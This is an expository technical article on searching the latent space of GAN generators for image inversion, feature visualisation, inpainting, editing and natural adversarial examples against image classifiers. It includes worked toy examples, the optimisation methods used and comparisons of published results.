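# Searching the latent space of GAN generators for feature visualisation, natural adversarial examples and image editing

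## What searching a generator's latent space means

Latent-space search methods take a trained image generator, keep its weights fixed, and look for an input that makes it produce an image with a wanted property. The image might match the undamaged part of a photograph or follow an edit that a user has sketched. It might also strongly activate one artificial neuron in another network, or cause a classifier, a network that labels images, to give a wrong answer. Researchers in computer graphics and neural networks took up the idea around 2016, and most of them used the generator half of a generative adversarial network (GAN).

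Diffusion models, which turn noise into a picture over many small steps, replaced GANs for most image generation in the early 2020s. But the search problem does not depend on how the generator was made.

### Generator, discriminator and latent code

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, trained two networks against each other. The generator G takes a vector z of random numbers and outputs an image G(z). The discriminator D takes an image and outputs the estimated probability that it came from the training data and not from the generator. The paper's analogy is a contest between counterfeiters and police, in which each side's progress forces the other to improve. In symbols,

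$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))],$$

where x runs over training images and z over random vectors. The first term is high when D gives real images a probability near 1, the second when D gives generated images a probability near 0. Training moves D's weights to raise the sum and G's weights to lower it.

Training alternates between the two networks. It draws a batch of random vectors and a batch of real images and moves D's weights a step up the gradient, then draws fresh vectors and moves G's weights a step down. The generator learns only from the gradient that passes back through the discriminator, and never receives a training image. This gradient indicates how the generated pixels would have to change to raise D's output. It is weak early in training, because D can reject crude images with near certainty and the second term becomes nearly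 flat. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggested that G maximise log D(G(z)) instead, which has the same fixed point and gives stronger gradients at the start.

They also proved that, with unlimited capacity and a discriminator that reaches its optimum at every step, the generated images end up with exactly the same distribution as the training images, and D outputs ½ everywhere. This isn't guaranteed for real networks. If G trains too long without updates to D, it can map many different vectors to the same image and lose variety. A later search can't find kinds of images that G no longer produces, because no vector maps to them.

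The vector z is the latent code, and the set of all such vectors is the latent space. The generator in *Semantic Image Inpainting with Deep Generative Models* (Yeh, Chen and colleagues, 2016) turns 100 numbers, each between −1 and 1, into a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, or 12,288 numbers. It cannot produce almost all of the possible combinations of pixel values. The images it can produce form its range. *Generative Visual Manipulation on the Natural Image Manifold* (Zhu, Krähenbühl and colleagues, 2016) treats a generator's range as an approximation to the "natural image manifold", a thin curved surface in the space of all pixel arrays on which realistic images are assumed to lie.

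Two features of a GAN make its latent space searchable. First, nearby codes tend to give similar images. When Zhu and colleagues added a little random noise to the code of a generated shirt, they got variants of that shirt, and moving in a straight line between two codes gave a smooth transition from one shirt to the other. Second, the generator is differentiable, so one can calculate how each pixel responds to a small change in each number of the code.

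The original GAN has no way to map an image back to its code. To find the code for a photograph x, one must search for the z that makes G(z) as close to x as possible. This task is called GAN inversion. In *GAN Inversion*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2021) write it as minimising a distance ℓ(G(z), x), which can compare raw pixels or features that another network computes from them.

### The shared objective

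Inversion is one case of a more general problem:

$$z^* = \arg\min_z \; L(G(z)) + \lambda R(z).$$

The task loss L is low when the image matches what the user wants. The penalty R is high for codes that look implausible or lie far from a chosen starting point, and λ sets its weight.

For inversion, L need only compare two images. In other uses it contains a second trained network, the target network, which is the one under study. In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) looked for the code whose image most strongly activates a chosen unit h of a network Φ. They maximised Φ_h(G(z)) minus a small multiple of the code's length, which is equivalent to minimising the negative. Their code is a vector of image features, not random noise, because their generator had learned to rebuild images from a classifier's features. In the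 forward pass of each search step, the generator produces an image from the code, and the target network computes the unit's activation for that image. Backpropagation then carries the derivative from the unit back through the pixels to the code. Training a network uses the same calculation to change weights, but here both networks' weights stay fixed and only the code changes.

The penalties vary more than the losses. Zhu and colleagues, who edit photographs, penalise the squared distance from the original picture's code. Yeh and colleagues keep every number in the code between −1 and 1, the range sampled in training, and also penalise images to which the discriminator assigns a low probability of being real. When searching for images that activate a unit, limiting each number to roughly the values that real images produce substantially improved the pictures. Search algorithms also differ,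 and some later methods enlarge the latent space.

### Why search codes instead of pixels

The older approach adjusts the pixels directly and uses no generator. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced activation maximisation in this form. For a unit with activation h(x), they looked for

$$x^* = \arg\max_{\|x\| = \rho} h(x),$$

the image of fixed overall intensity ρ that activates the unit most. They started from random pixels, moved the image a step along the gradient, rescaled it to the average intensity of the dataset, and repeated until the activation stopped rising. Their networks had three hidden layers and their images were small: handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels and 12-by-12 patches of natural scenes. Most of the nine random starts they tried for each unit led to roughly the same pattern, and the patterns looked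 interpretable.

On larger networks, the same method gives much worse pictures. According to the article *Feature Visualization* (2017), unconstrained optimisation produces noise and fine repetitive patterns that strongly activate the unit but do not occur in real photographs. The network's architecture seems to be part of the cause. Layers that skip or pool pixels create a checkerboard pattern in the gradient, and the search copies it into the image.

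A confident classification also does not guarantee a recognisable picture. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) evolved images by randomly mutating them and keeping those that a classifier scored highest. Within 50 generations, they had images that looked like static but that a digit classifier labelled as digits with at least 99.99% confidence. They also used gradient ascent on the pixels to fool a classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Its confidence reached 99.99% while the images stayed mostly unrecognisable. Adding the evolved images to the digit classifier's training set as a separate class did not make it harder to fool, even after 15 rounds.

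A search that starts from a real photograph runs into a related problem. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change r to an image x that makes a classifier f output a chosen wrong label l:

$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x + r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m.$$

The last condition keeps all m pixel values within their legal limits. They called the results adversarial examples, and found one for every image they tried on every network they studied, usually with a barely visible change. These changes do far more damage than random noise. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made handwritten digits almost illegible but still left 51% of them correctly classified, whereas adversarial changes of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. The problem persists with newer training methods, and *Most Convolutional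 Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) analyses it theoretically.

The 2014 work on fooling images suggests why pixel search can produce unrealistic images and what a generator could add. A classifier models p(y | x), the probability of a label given an image. It divides the space of all pixel arrays into regions, and the region for "lion" can be vastly larger than the part of it that contains photographs of lions. Pixel search can therefore reach images that are classified as lions but are far from any photograph of one. A model that also supplied p(x), the probability of the image itself, could discount such images, but in 2014 no such model could handle ImageNet.

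The images a GAN's generator can produce form its range, and a search over latent codes cannot leave that range. The generator therefore acts as an image prior by excluding every image outside it. It does not provide an explicit density p(x), which Goodfellow and colleagues list among the disadvantages of GANs.

A stricter option is to search only existing photographs, which rules out noise altogether. But if a unit responds to a photograph of a lawn mower on grass, it is unclear whether the mower or the grass matters, and the collection may not contain a picture that would settle it. A generator can compose images that no one has photographed. However, *Feature Visualization* notes that it may then be unclear which parts of the result come from the network under study and which come from the prior.

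### A generator with two pixels

In a very small example, the code z is a single number, the image is a pair of pixels, and G(z) = (z, 2z). The second pixel is then twice as bright as the first in every image the generator can produce. On a graph with one axis per pixel, the generator's range is a straight line through the origin.

The photograph (3, 5) is not on the line, so no code reproduces it exactly. The closest match minimises the squared error (z − 3)² + (2z − 5)². The derivative, 10z − 26, is zero at z = 2.6, which gives the reconstruction (2.6, 5.2) and a remaining squared error of 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.2.

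Gradient descent finds this code by starting at z = 0, where the image is (0, 0) and the derivatives of the error with respect to the two pixels are −6 and −10. A unit change in z moves the first pixel by 1 and the second by 2, so the derivative with respect to the code is −6 × 1 − 10 × 2 = −26. With a step size of 0.05, the code moves to 1.3, and each further step halves the remaining distance to 2.6. Real generators are not linear, so their error surfaces can have many local minima and a search can stop at a poor one.

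**Filling in a missing pixel.** Suppose only the first pixel, 3, has survived. The loss (z − 3)² is zero at z = 3, where the generator outputs 6 for the missing pixel. If the undamaged photograph was (3, 5), the restored pixel is wrong by 1, but the loss doesn't reflect this error because it measures only the visible pixel.

Suppose a user edits the reconstruction at z = 2.6 by asking for a first pixel of 4. With a penalty of (z − 2.6)² for moving away from the original, the loss is (z − 4)² + (z − 2.6)², which is smallest halfway between the two values, at z = 3.3. The edited image is (3.3, 6.6), so the second pixel has changed too, although the user only asked to change the first. This is often useful in a real photograph, where changing a shoe's colour should also change its shading.

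**Activating a unit.** A unit that sums the two pixels has activation 3z on generated images, which grows without limit as z increases. Subtracting a penalty of 0.5z² gives the objective 3z − 0.5z², which is largest at z = 3, where the image is (3, 6) and the activation is 9. The second pixel is twice as bright as the first, even though the unit weights them equally, because the generator fixes that ratio. A search over pixels, with the corresponding penalty of half the sum of their squares, would return (1, 1).

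**Changing a classifier's answer.** Suppose a classifier outputs A when the pixels sum to less than 9 and B otherwise. The reconstruction at z = 2.6 has a sum of 7.8, so its label is A. Moving the code by 0.4, to z = 3, raises the sum to 9 and changes the label to B. A pixel search from the same starting image would add 0.6 to each pixel and arrive at (3.2, 5.8). This move is slightly shorter in pixel space, 0.85 against 0.89, but it leaves the line. Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, illustrate their method with a similar picture, in which the data lie on a curve. The nearest misclassified point in the input space is off the curve, where no data occur. The latent-space search moves along the curve to a different misclassified point, which they call a natural adversarial example. Their search samples codes and needs no gradient from the classifier.

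Whether (3, 6) is an adversarial example depends on how people would label it, which the formulas don't determine. The classifier has made a mistake if people would still label it A, but if they would label it B, the classifier is right and the search has only found the border between the two classes. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018) makes this human judgement part of the definition and drops the requirement that the image resemble an existing one. It defines an unrestricted adversarial example as any image that people can label and that the classifier labels differently. If people saw A up to z = 4, every code from 3 to 4 would yield one.

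The table gives the usual objective for each use. The generator's weights are fixed in all of them.

| Use | Loss to minimise over z | Also held fixed | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling in missing parts | Difference from the visible pixels, plus a penalty for images the discriminator rates as unreal | Visible pixels, discriminator | Realistic content that fits its surroundings; it need not equal the lost original |
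| Reconstructing a photograph | Distance between G(z) and the photograph, in pixels or features | Photograph, feature network if any | A close match |
| Editing | Departure from the requested edit, plus distance from the original code | Requested edit, original code | The edit appears and the picture stays realistic |
| Activating a unit | Negative activation, plus a penalty on the size of the code | Target network | High activation and an image that people can interpret |
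| Natural adversarial example | Distance from the input's code, on condition that the classifier's answer changes | Input's code, classifier | A changed answer on an image that still looks natural and close to the input |
| Unrestricted adversarial example | Negative log-probability of a wrong label, plus penalties for leaving the neighbourhood of a random code and for losing the intended class | Random starting code, target classifier, a second classifier that checks the class | People see the intended class and the target classifier gives another |

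## How the search is run

Besides an objective, the user has to choose which numbers the search can change, where it starts, which algorithm it uses, and how to keep the latent code plausible.

### Which space to search

The smallest space to search is usually that of the original noise vector, often written Z. In BigGAN, a 2018 generator trained on ImageNet, Z has 128 dimensions. BigGAN also takes one of 1,000 class labels, which a linear layer turns into 128 further numbers. *Transforming and Projecting Images into Class-conditional Generative Networks* (Huh, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) searches over these numbers as well as the noise vector, because the label itself is discrete and can't be changed in small gradient steps.

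StyleGAN, a family of generators best known for portraits, adds an intermediate space called W. A network of eight layers turns the 512 numbers of z into another 512 numbers, w. Each later layer of the generator uses w to set the mean and variance of its feature maps. A StyleGAN that produces images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has 18 such layers, and normally all of them receive the same w. *Image2StyleGAN* (Abdal, Qin and Wonka, 2019) searches for a separate w for each layer. This extended space, W+, has 18 × 512 = 9,216 dimensions.

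Image2StyleGAN tested the search on 25 pictures of faces, cats, dogs, cars and paintings, using a generator trained only on faces. Searching W did not give reasonable matches. Searching W+ reproduced even the cars and paintings, though somewhat less well than the faces.

The best match in W+ can't be worse than the best match in W, because W+ includes every case in which the 18 vectors are equal. But the generator was not trained to make realistic faces from arbitrary combinations of 18 vectors. For example, giving each pixel its own code turns the two-pixel generator G(z) = (z, 2z) into (z₁, 2z₂), which reproduces the photograph (3, 5) exactly with z₁ = 3 and z₂ = 2.5. But it can also reproduce every other pair of pixels, so a visible first pixel no longer gives any information about a missing second one.

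Something similar happened in W+ when Abdal and colleagues erased the nose from a portrait. The search reproduced the face without its nose. Codes for faces lay about 31 units from the average face's code, while those for cats lay about 71 units away and those for paintings about 104. Blends between two non-face pictures showed the outlines of human faces. Abdal and colleagues conjecture that the early layers still generate a face, which the later layers cover.

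*Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* (2019), which introduced StyleGAN2, searches W rather than W+. It argues that a code in W corresponds to an image the generator could have produced, while W+ can match arbitrary images that should have no code.

**Internal layers.** The search can also run over the activations of an internal layer. Cutting the generator at that layer gives G(z) = G₂(G₁(z)), where G₁ is the part before the cut and G₂ the part after it. The search then looks for activations h that make G₂(h) match the photograph. The layers in G₁ no longer restrict the result, so a later cut lets the search match more images. If the cut is at the output, the search can match every image perfectly because no layers remain after it.

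Pividori, Grinblat and Uzal (2019), in *Exploiting GAN Internal Capacity for High-Quality Reconstruction of Natural Images*, cut BigGAN after its first layer, a linear map. The output of such a layer typically has ten to a hundred times as many dimensions as z, but codes reach only a flat subspace of it. The authors first looked for the best code z\* and then for a displacement δ away from that subspace:

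$$\delta^* = \arg\min_\delta \; L\big(x, G_2(G_1(z^*) + \delta)\big) + \lambda_2 \|\delta\|_1.$$

The penalty adds up the absolute values of δ's entries and drives many of them to zero, so the result leaves the subspace in few directions. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the first step found images with related content that differed substantially from the originals. The second step reduced the error to about the same as for generated images. Without any penalty, the search could match the photograph, but then shifting h in any direction immediately degraded the image.

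**Noise maps and weights.** StyleGAN also adds a map of random noise at each layer, which supplies fine detail. *Image2StyleGAN++* (2019) fits a W+ code first and the noise maps afterwards, because optimising both together is unstable. This raised the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic measure of pixel error, from about 20 to as much as 45 decibels. On a brightness scale of 0 to 255, the typical error fell from about 25 to as little as 1.4. The risk is that the noise maps simply store the picture, so the StyleGAN2 search, which also optimises them, penalises correlations between neighbouring noise values at several scales.

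Some methods adjust the generator's weights as a last step. Huh and colleagues find the best code with the weights fixed, then fine-tune the weights θ with a penalty of 1,000 × ‖θ − θ₀‖² for moving away from their original values θ₀. *Image Inversion* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a related method, PTI, which also combines a latent search with fine-tuning to one picture. A close match obtained this way is no longer evidence that the original generator could produce the image, and the freedom that improves the match often makes the result harder to edit.

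### Where to start

The starting point matters because a search can stop at a local minimum, a code that is better than those near it but worse than one farther away. For example, the generator G(z) = (z, z²) has a curved range, where pixel values are relative to mid-grey. For the target (0.5, 4), the squared error is (z − 0.5)² + (z² − 4)². Gradient descent with small steps from z = 1 reaches z ≈ 1.91 and an error of 2.11, the lowest possible. From z = −1, it stops at z ≈ −1.83, with an error of 5.85.

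The simplest remedy is to start from several random codes and keep the best result. Huh and colleagues used 18 starts for each of 160 ImageNet photographs. They measured error with LPIPS, which compares the features a trained network computes from two images and is calibrated on human judgements of similarity. With Adam, a common form of gradient descent, the average error over the starts was 0.41 and the best was 0.33. The generator and the loss were the same each time, so the difference comes entirely from the search.

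The search can also start from the average code, the mean w. Abdal and colleagues got a 12% lower loss for faces this way than by starting from random numbers, but random starts did 8 to 9% better for dogs and cars. This fits their view that face codes form a single cluster with everything else scattered around it, although each category contained only five images.

An encoder predicts the starting code from the photograph. One way to train it is to generate images from random codes and minimise the error in predicting those codes. Another is to minimise the difference between a photograph x and its reconstruction G(E(x)), where E is the encoder and the generator G stays fixed. A trained encoder produces a code in a single pass, whereas Abdal and colleagues' search took up to seven minutes per image on an Nvidia V100 graphics processor. But encoders often lose details, including a person's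 identity, and tend to do badly on images unlike their training data.

Hybrid methods start from the code an encoder predicts and refine it by optimisation, as Zhu and colleagues did in 2016. Xia and colleagues describe a later variant in which the encoder repeatedly takes the photograph and the current reconstruction and predicts a correction to the code. In Huh and colleagues' tests, the encoder alone had an average LPIPS error of 0.62, far worse than Adam from random starts. Refining the encoder's code with Adam greatly reduced the error, but only to about the same average as Adam reached from random starts.

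Searches for images that activate a unit seem to depend less on the starting point, perhaps because many different images can activate it strongly. *XDream* (Xiao and Kreiman, 2020) repeated such searches from ten sets of random codes. The standard deviation of the final activation was below 10%, although the images differed in their pixels. Starting from the 20 photographs that activated the unit most, out of 1.4 million, helped somewhat in the deeper layers of the target network but had no detectable benefit in an early layer.

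### Gradient descent and random sampling

Gradient descent is the usual choice when the target network's weights are available. It needs a derivative for every operation between the code and the loss. Adam, a form of gradient descent, keeps running averages of each derivative and its square, and uses them to set a separate step size for each number in the code. In Abdal and colleagues' experiments, the loss settled after about 1,000 steps for a face, 3,000 for a cat, dog or car, and 5,000 for a painting. Adam's main weakness is that it follows the local slope and can end in a poor minimum nearby. The StyleGAN2 search counters this by adding random noise to the code, strong at first and then fading, so it explores more widely before settling.

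The choice of loss also affects how easily the search gets stuck. When Pividori and colleagues compared only pixels, the search often stopped before it recovered the code of an image that BigGAN had generated. Comparing features from an image classifier as well fixed this. Abdal and colleagues saw pixel-only searches for cars and paintings drift towards the average face.

Some targets provide no gradient, such as a living neuron, which gives only a firing rate, or a classifier behind an online service, which may return only its output. Random sampling works in both cases because it needs just one score per image, but its best result improves slowly as more images are tested. Xiao and Kreiman found that the highest activation among n randomly chosen photographs grew roughly with the logarithm of n. For a classifier's goldfish unit, the best of 10,000 photographs reached 30.7 and the best of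 all 1.4 million reached 40.6. A search over latent codes reached 72.4 after testing 10,000 generated images. Sampling is more practical when the answer should lie near a known code, as in Zhao and colleagues' search for natural adversarial examples.

### Evolutionary search

XDream, the method that produced the 72.4, uses a genetic algorithm. It keeps a population of 20 codes, scores their images, and forms the next generation by recombining and mutating the better-scoring codes. It does this 500 times. XDream was originally designed to find images that excite neurons in the visual cortex of macaques.

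The covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES) replaces the population with a probability distribution over codes. The distribution is a multivariate normal with a mean m, an overall step size σ and a covariance matrix C, which determines how far it stretches in each direction. Hansen (2016), in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, sets out one generation as follows:

1. Draw λ codes from the normal distribution with mean m and covariance σ²C. The default λ is 4 + 3 ln n, rounded down after the multiplication, where n is the number of dimensions. This gives 18 codes for n = 128 and 22 for n = 512.
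2. Generate an image from each code, score it and rank the codes.
3. Move m to a weighted average of the better half, with the largest weight on the best code.
4. Adjust σ by comparing the recent moves of the mean. If they point in similar directions, their sum is longer than random moves would produce, and σ grows. If they cancel out, σ shrinks.
5. Stretch C along the recent path of the mean and along the steps that led to good codes. The default version also shrinks it along steps that led to bad ones.

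For the generator G(z) = (z, 2z) and the photograph (3, 5), the code has one dimension and the default λ is 4. Suppose the mean starts at 0 and the four draws are −1.2, −0.3, 0.4 and 1.5. Their squared errors are 72.4, 42.25, 24.4 and 6.25. The two best codes, 1.5 and 0.4, get weights of about 0.8 and 0.2, so the mean moves to 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 1.28. The best possible code is 2.6, so the mean has moved about halfway there in one generation, without using a derivative.

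CMA-ES uses only the ranking of the scores, so the target network can output a probability, its logarithm or any other quantity that puts the images in the same order. The score doesn't have to come from a neural network. *Evolving Mario Levels in the Latent Space* (2018) used CMA-ES to search the 32-dimensional latent space of a GAN that generates video-game levels, with scores for properties such as tile distribution and difficulty.

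The number of distinct entries in the CMA-ES covariance matrix grows quickly with the size of the space. It is 131,328 for 512 dimensions and about 42 million for W+, far more than a search could estimate from a few thousand images. CMA-ES can also end in a local minimum. Hansen recommends restarts with larger populations, which search more widely but converge more slowly.

The best gradient-free method depends on the target. Xiao and Kreiman compared their genetic algorithm with natural evolution strategies, a relative of CMA-ES, and with finite differences, which estimate the slope by changing the code slightly and comparing scores. On units without noise, the genetic algorithm did better than both alternatives in the early layers of one classifier and worse than both in its later layers. When they added noise resembling the variability of real neurons, finite differences did worse than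 the genetic algorithm in every layer they tested and often failed to find good images.

### Combining evolution with gradients

CMA-ES explores widely but refines slowly near a solution, whereas Adam does the reverse. Huh and colleagues combined them in BasinCMA. CMA-ES draws a set of codes, and Adam improves each one for 30 steps. CMA-ES then updates its distribution using the improved codes and their losses, so a mediocre code counts as good if a short descent from it reaches a low loss. The method runs for 30 rounds, with 300 Adam steps in the last one, and returns the code with the lowest loss.

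The table gives LPIPS errors (lower is better) on the 160 ImageNet photographs. L-BFGS is a gradient method that also estimates the curvature of the loss.

| Algorithm | Average of 18 starts | Best of 18 starts |
|---|---|---|
| L-BFGS | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Adam | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| CMA-ES | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| CMA-ES with Adam | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| BasinCMA | 0.29 | 0.26 |

CMA-ES alone has a slightly lower average error than Adam but a worse best result, which is consistent with how slowly it refines a solution. BasinCMA's average error is lower than that of the best of 18 Adam runs. Huh and colleagues suggest that BigGAN's latent space may be smooth locally but not globally, which would explain why gradients help only after another method has found the right region.

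The full method first runs a separate search for the position, size and brightness of the object in the photograph. BigGAN places most objects near the centre, even more so than ImageNet does, so there may be no latent code that produces the same object in a corner. With these adjustments and with the search starting from an encoder's output, the average pixel error fell from 0.82 to 0.71, although the LPIPS error in the table rose from 0.29 to 0.32.

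BasinCMA needs everything Adam needs, including gradients through the target or comparison network, and multiplies the number of gradient steps. It still failed on rotated, largely hidden or unusual objects.

According to Chen and colleagues, by 2025 researchers had largely stopped optimising GAN codes image by image, because it is slow and diffusion models had become available. Inverting a diffusion model is a similar problem, which requires finding the initial noise and sometimes the intermediate states.

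### Keeping the code plausible

Even in the original latent space, a search can reach codes that were almost never used in training. Many generators are trained on codes whose entries are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The negative log-probability of such a code is ‖z‖²/2 plus a constant, so penalising the squared length seems a natural way to discourage improbable codes. Pividori and colleagues do this in the first step of their search.

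In high dimensions, however, typical samples lie far from the most probable point, which is zero. Each squared entry averages 1, so the squared length of a 512-dimensional code averages 512, with a standard deviation of 32. The length is therefore near √512 ≈ 22.6, and about 95% of codes have lengths between 21.2 and 24.0. Few codes lie near zero because there is very little volume there. As the distance r from zero increases, the density falls as exp(−r²/2) while the volume of a thin shell grows as r⁵¹¹. Their product peaks near r = 22.6, and at half that distance it is about 10⁷⁰ times smaller.

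A penalty that pulls the code towards zero therefore moves it away from the codes used to train the generator. Xia and colleagues describe the distribution as a "soap bubble", with almost all codes near the surface. They report that PULSE, a method for reconstructing sharp images from degraded ones, searches on the surface of a sphere for this reason. One could also penalise the difference between the code's length and 22.6.

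Short codes can still give good pictures. Restricting BigGAN's codes to smaller values than in training makes individual images look better but usually reduces variety. The penalty is more of a problem if the aim is to learn what the generator typically produces, or to find an unusual image.

Huh and colleagues clipped the latent code, setting every entry above 2 to 2 and every entry below −2 to −2. Wider limits gave closer matches but less useful edits. Clipping limits each entry but doesn't keep the code at a typical length. A code with every entry at ±2 is twice as long as a typical one, whatever the number of dimensions. Clipping suits Yeh and colleagues' generator better, because it was trained on codes with fixed limits.

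A discriminator term, such as the log(1 − D(G(z))) that Yeh and colleagues add to the loss, scores the image instead of the code, so it can penalise an implausible image even if every number in its code is within limits. It requires the discriminator as well as the generator, and because the discriminator is also a network, the search may find images that raise the discriminator's output without looking more realistic.

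**Learned priors.** For W there is no simple formula for which codes are typical, because a trained network produces them. Wulff and Torralba (2020), in *Improving Inversion and Generation Diversity in StyleGAN using a Gaussianized Latent Space*, found that a simple nonlinear operation makes the distribution of these codes approximately Gaussian. In a related method that Xia and colleagues describe, the operation multiplies the negative entries of w by 5, which undoes the last step of the network that produced them. One can then estimate a mean μ and covariance Σ from many sampled codes and penalise a transformed code v by

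$$(v - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (v - \mu).$$

This penalty accounts for how much each direction normally varies and which entries vary together. Wulff and Torralba found that, without such a prior, a code could reproduce a photograph well, yet a small change to the code would badly distort the image. Adding the prior made interpolations between images smoother. The soap-bubble effect applies here too, since the penalty is smallest at the mean. Some feature-visualisation methods instead learn a prior by training a network to remove noise from codes.

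### Telling a failed search from a limited generator

A poor match can mean that the generator can't produce the image or that the search didn't find the best code. In the example with the curved range, the search from z = −1 ended with an error of 5.85. The lowest error any code can reach is 2.11, so the other 3.74 is there because the optimiser didn't find the best code. For a real generator nobody knows the lowest possible error, so we can't tell from the final loss alone how much of it comes from the generator and how much from the search.

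A search can be tested directly on images the generator produced, because each one has an exact code. The StyleGAN2 researchers generated images with the original StyleGAN and searched W for their codes. The reconstructions were often only reasonably close, with clear differences in the backgrounds. Since exact codes existed, the search had failed to find them, apparently because the mapping from W to images was too complicated. The same method and settings reconstructed StyleGAN2's images almost perfectly, though reconstructions of real photographs still differed visibly from the originals.

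Abdal and colleagues reconstructed a photograph in W+, used the reconstruction as the next target, and repeated this seven times. From the second round on, a perfect match was possible because the generator had produced the target itself, but each round still lost a little more detail. They suspect this was due to slow convergence near local minima.

Pividori and colleagues ran this kind of check with BigGAN. They recovered 1,000 generated images with negligible error, then applied the same search to 1,000 photographs and got much larger errors. They concluded that BigGAN's latent space does not contain those photographs. The check makes this likely but does not prove it, because the loss for a photograph may have more local minima than the loss for a generated image.

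## Filling in missing parts of an image

When part of an image is missing, one can search for a latent vector whose generated image matches the remaining part, then use that generated image to fill the gap. Yeh and colleagues built an inpainting method this way. They trained the generator and discriminator only on undamaged images, so the same two networks can fill a hole of any shape without retraining.

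### Yeh and colleagues' method

The damaged image y comes with a mask M, a grid of the same size with a 1 for every surviving pixel and a 0 for every missing one. A plain comparison would count all surviving pixels equally, and around a hole in the middle of a face many of them belong to the background. The method therefore weights each surviving pixel i by the share of missing pixels near it:

$$W_i = \frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j \in N(i)} (1 - M_j),$$

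where N(i) is the 7-by-7 window centred on i. Missing pixels get a weight of 0.

For a pixel right beside a straight edge of the hole, three of the window's seven columns lie inside the hole, so 21 of the 49 pixels are missing and the weight is about 0.43. The next two pixels outwards get 0.29 and 0.14, and pixels farther away get 0. If the hole is a square 32 pixels wide in a 64-by-64 image, only 420 of the 3,072 surviving pixels affect the loss. If 80% of the pixels are missing at random, surviving pixels have an average weight of about 0.78, and almost all of them affect the loss.

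The context loss adds up the weighted absolute differences between the generated image and the surviving pixels:

$$L_c(z) = \| W \odot (G(z) - y) \|_1,$$

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. Squared differences worked slightly less well. To this Yeh and colleagues add the discriminator term, which they call the prior loss:

$$L_p(z) = \lambda \log(1 - D(G(z))), \qquad \lambda = 0.003.$$

Because λ is so small, the prior loss can do little more than break ties between images that match the known pixels about equally well. Raising D's output from 0.5 to 0.99 lowers the total loss by about 0.012. If pixel values run from −1 to 1, an error of 0.03 in one colour channel of one pixel at the hole's edge raises it by about as much. Even so, Yeh and colleagues show faces that came out visibly wrong without the prior loss.

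The search starts from a random code of 100 numbers. At each step, Adam changes the code to lower L_c + L_p, and then every number is clipped to between −1 and 1. The search stops after 1,500 steps. Yeh and colleagues used the same settings for every dataset and mask.

Pasting the surviving pixels over the result often leaves a visible seam, because the generated part can have the right content in slightly the wrong shade. Poisson blending removes the seam by keeping the generated image's differences between neighbouring pixels and letting its absolute values shift:

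$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_x \|\nabla x - \nabla G(\hat{z})\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_i = y_i \text{ wherever } M_i = 1.$$

Suppose a row has three missing pixels between surviving values of 100 and 114, and the generator's values for the five positions are 90, 95, 93, 97 and 100. The steps between the generated values are +5, −2, +4 and +3, which add up to 10, but the surviving values differ by 14. Blending spreads the extra 4 evenly over the four steps and fills the gap with 106, 105 and 110.

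### Comparison with the Context Encoder

Yeh and colleagues compared their method with the Context Encoder, a 2016 network that takes the damaged image and predicts the missing content in a single pass. It needs examples of holes during training, so they trained it on all the masks used in the test. They tested both methods on celebrity faces (CelebA), house numbers photographed from the street (SVHN) and cars (Stanford Cars). The table gives the peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, where higher is better, for the Context Encoder first and the latent search second.

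| Missing part | CelebA | SVHN | Stanford Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central block | 21.3 / 19.4 | 22.3 / 19.0 | 14.1 / 13.5 |
| Irregular patches, about 25% | 19.2 / 17.4 | 22.3 / 19.8 | 14.0 / 14.1 |
| Random pixels, 80% | 20.6 / 22.8 | 24.1 / 33.0 | 16.1 / 18.9 |
| Half of the image | 15.5 / 13.7 | 19.1 / 14.6 | 12.6 / 11.1 |

The latent search scores higher than the Context Encoder on all three datasets when the missing pixels are scattered, but lower in eight of the other nine comparisons. Yeh and colleagues argue that the original image is only one of many valid ways to fill in the missing parts. In one of their examples, the Context Encoder's result scores 1.73 dB higher despite visible flaws, while the latent search produces a convincing face with a different hairstyle from the original.

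The measure penalises this. It depends only on the mean squared error, and halving that error raises the score by 3 dB. Suppose the hidden hair is equally likely to be dark (0) or light (1). A method that always fills in mid-grey has a squared error of 0.25. A method that picks dark or light at random has an error of 0 half the time and 1 the other half, which averages 0.5. Mid-grey therefore scores 3 dB better, even though the hair is never mid-grey. The Context Encoder's training rewards such averages, since its loss includes the squared error.

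The factor of two holds in general, so the reply can be tested. A method that returned each valid answer as often as it really occurs would have exactly twice the lowest achievable mean squared error, and should therefore trail any other method by no more than about 3 dB. On faces and cars the latent search trails by at most 1.9 dB, so different but valid answers could account for the whole gap. On house numbers it trails by 3.3 dB for central holes and 4.5 dB for missing halves, which suggests that some of its answers were poor.

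A later retest supports the same conclusion. Vitoria, Sintes and Ballester (2018), in *Semantic Image Inpainting Through Improved Wasserstein Generative Adversarial Networks*, added a loss term that compares brightness gradients as well as pixel values, and also trained a deeper generator. For central holes in house numbers, Yeh and colleagues' method had a mean squared error of 1,536. The extra term reduced it to 1,473 at best, and the new generator reduced it to 623. For central holes in faces, the three errors were 873, 794 and 785, so the new generator made little further difference.

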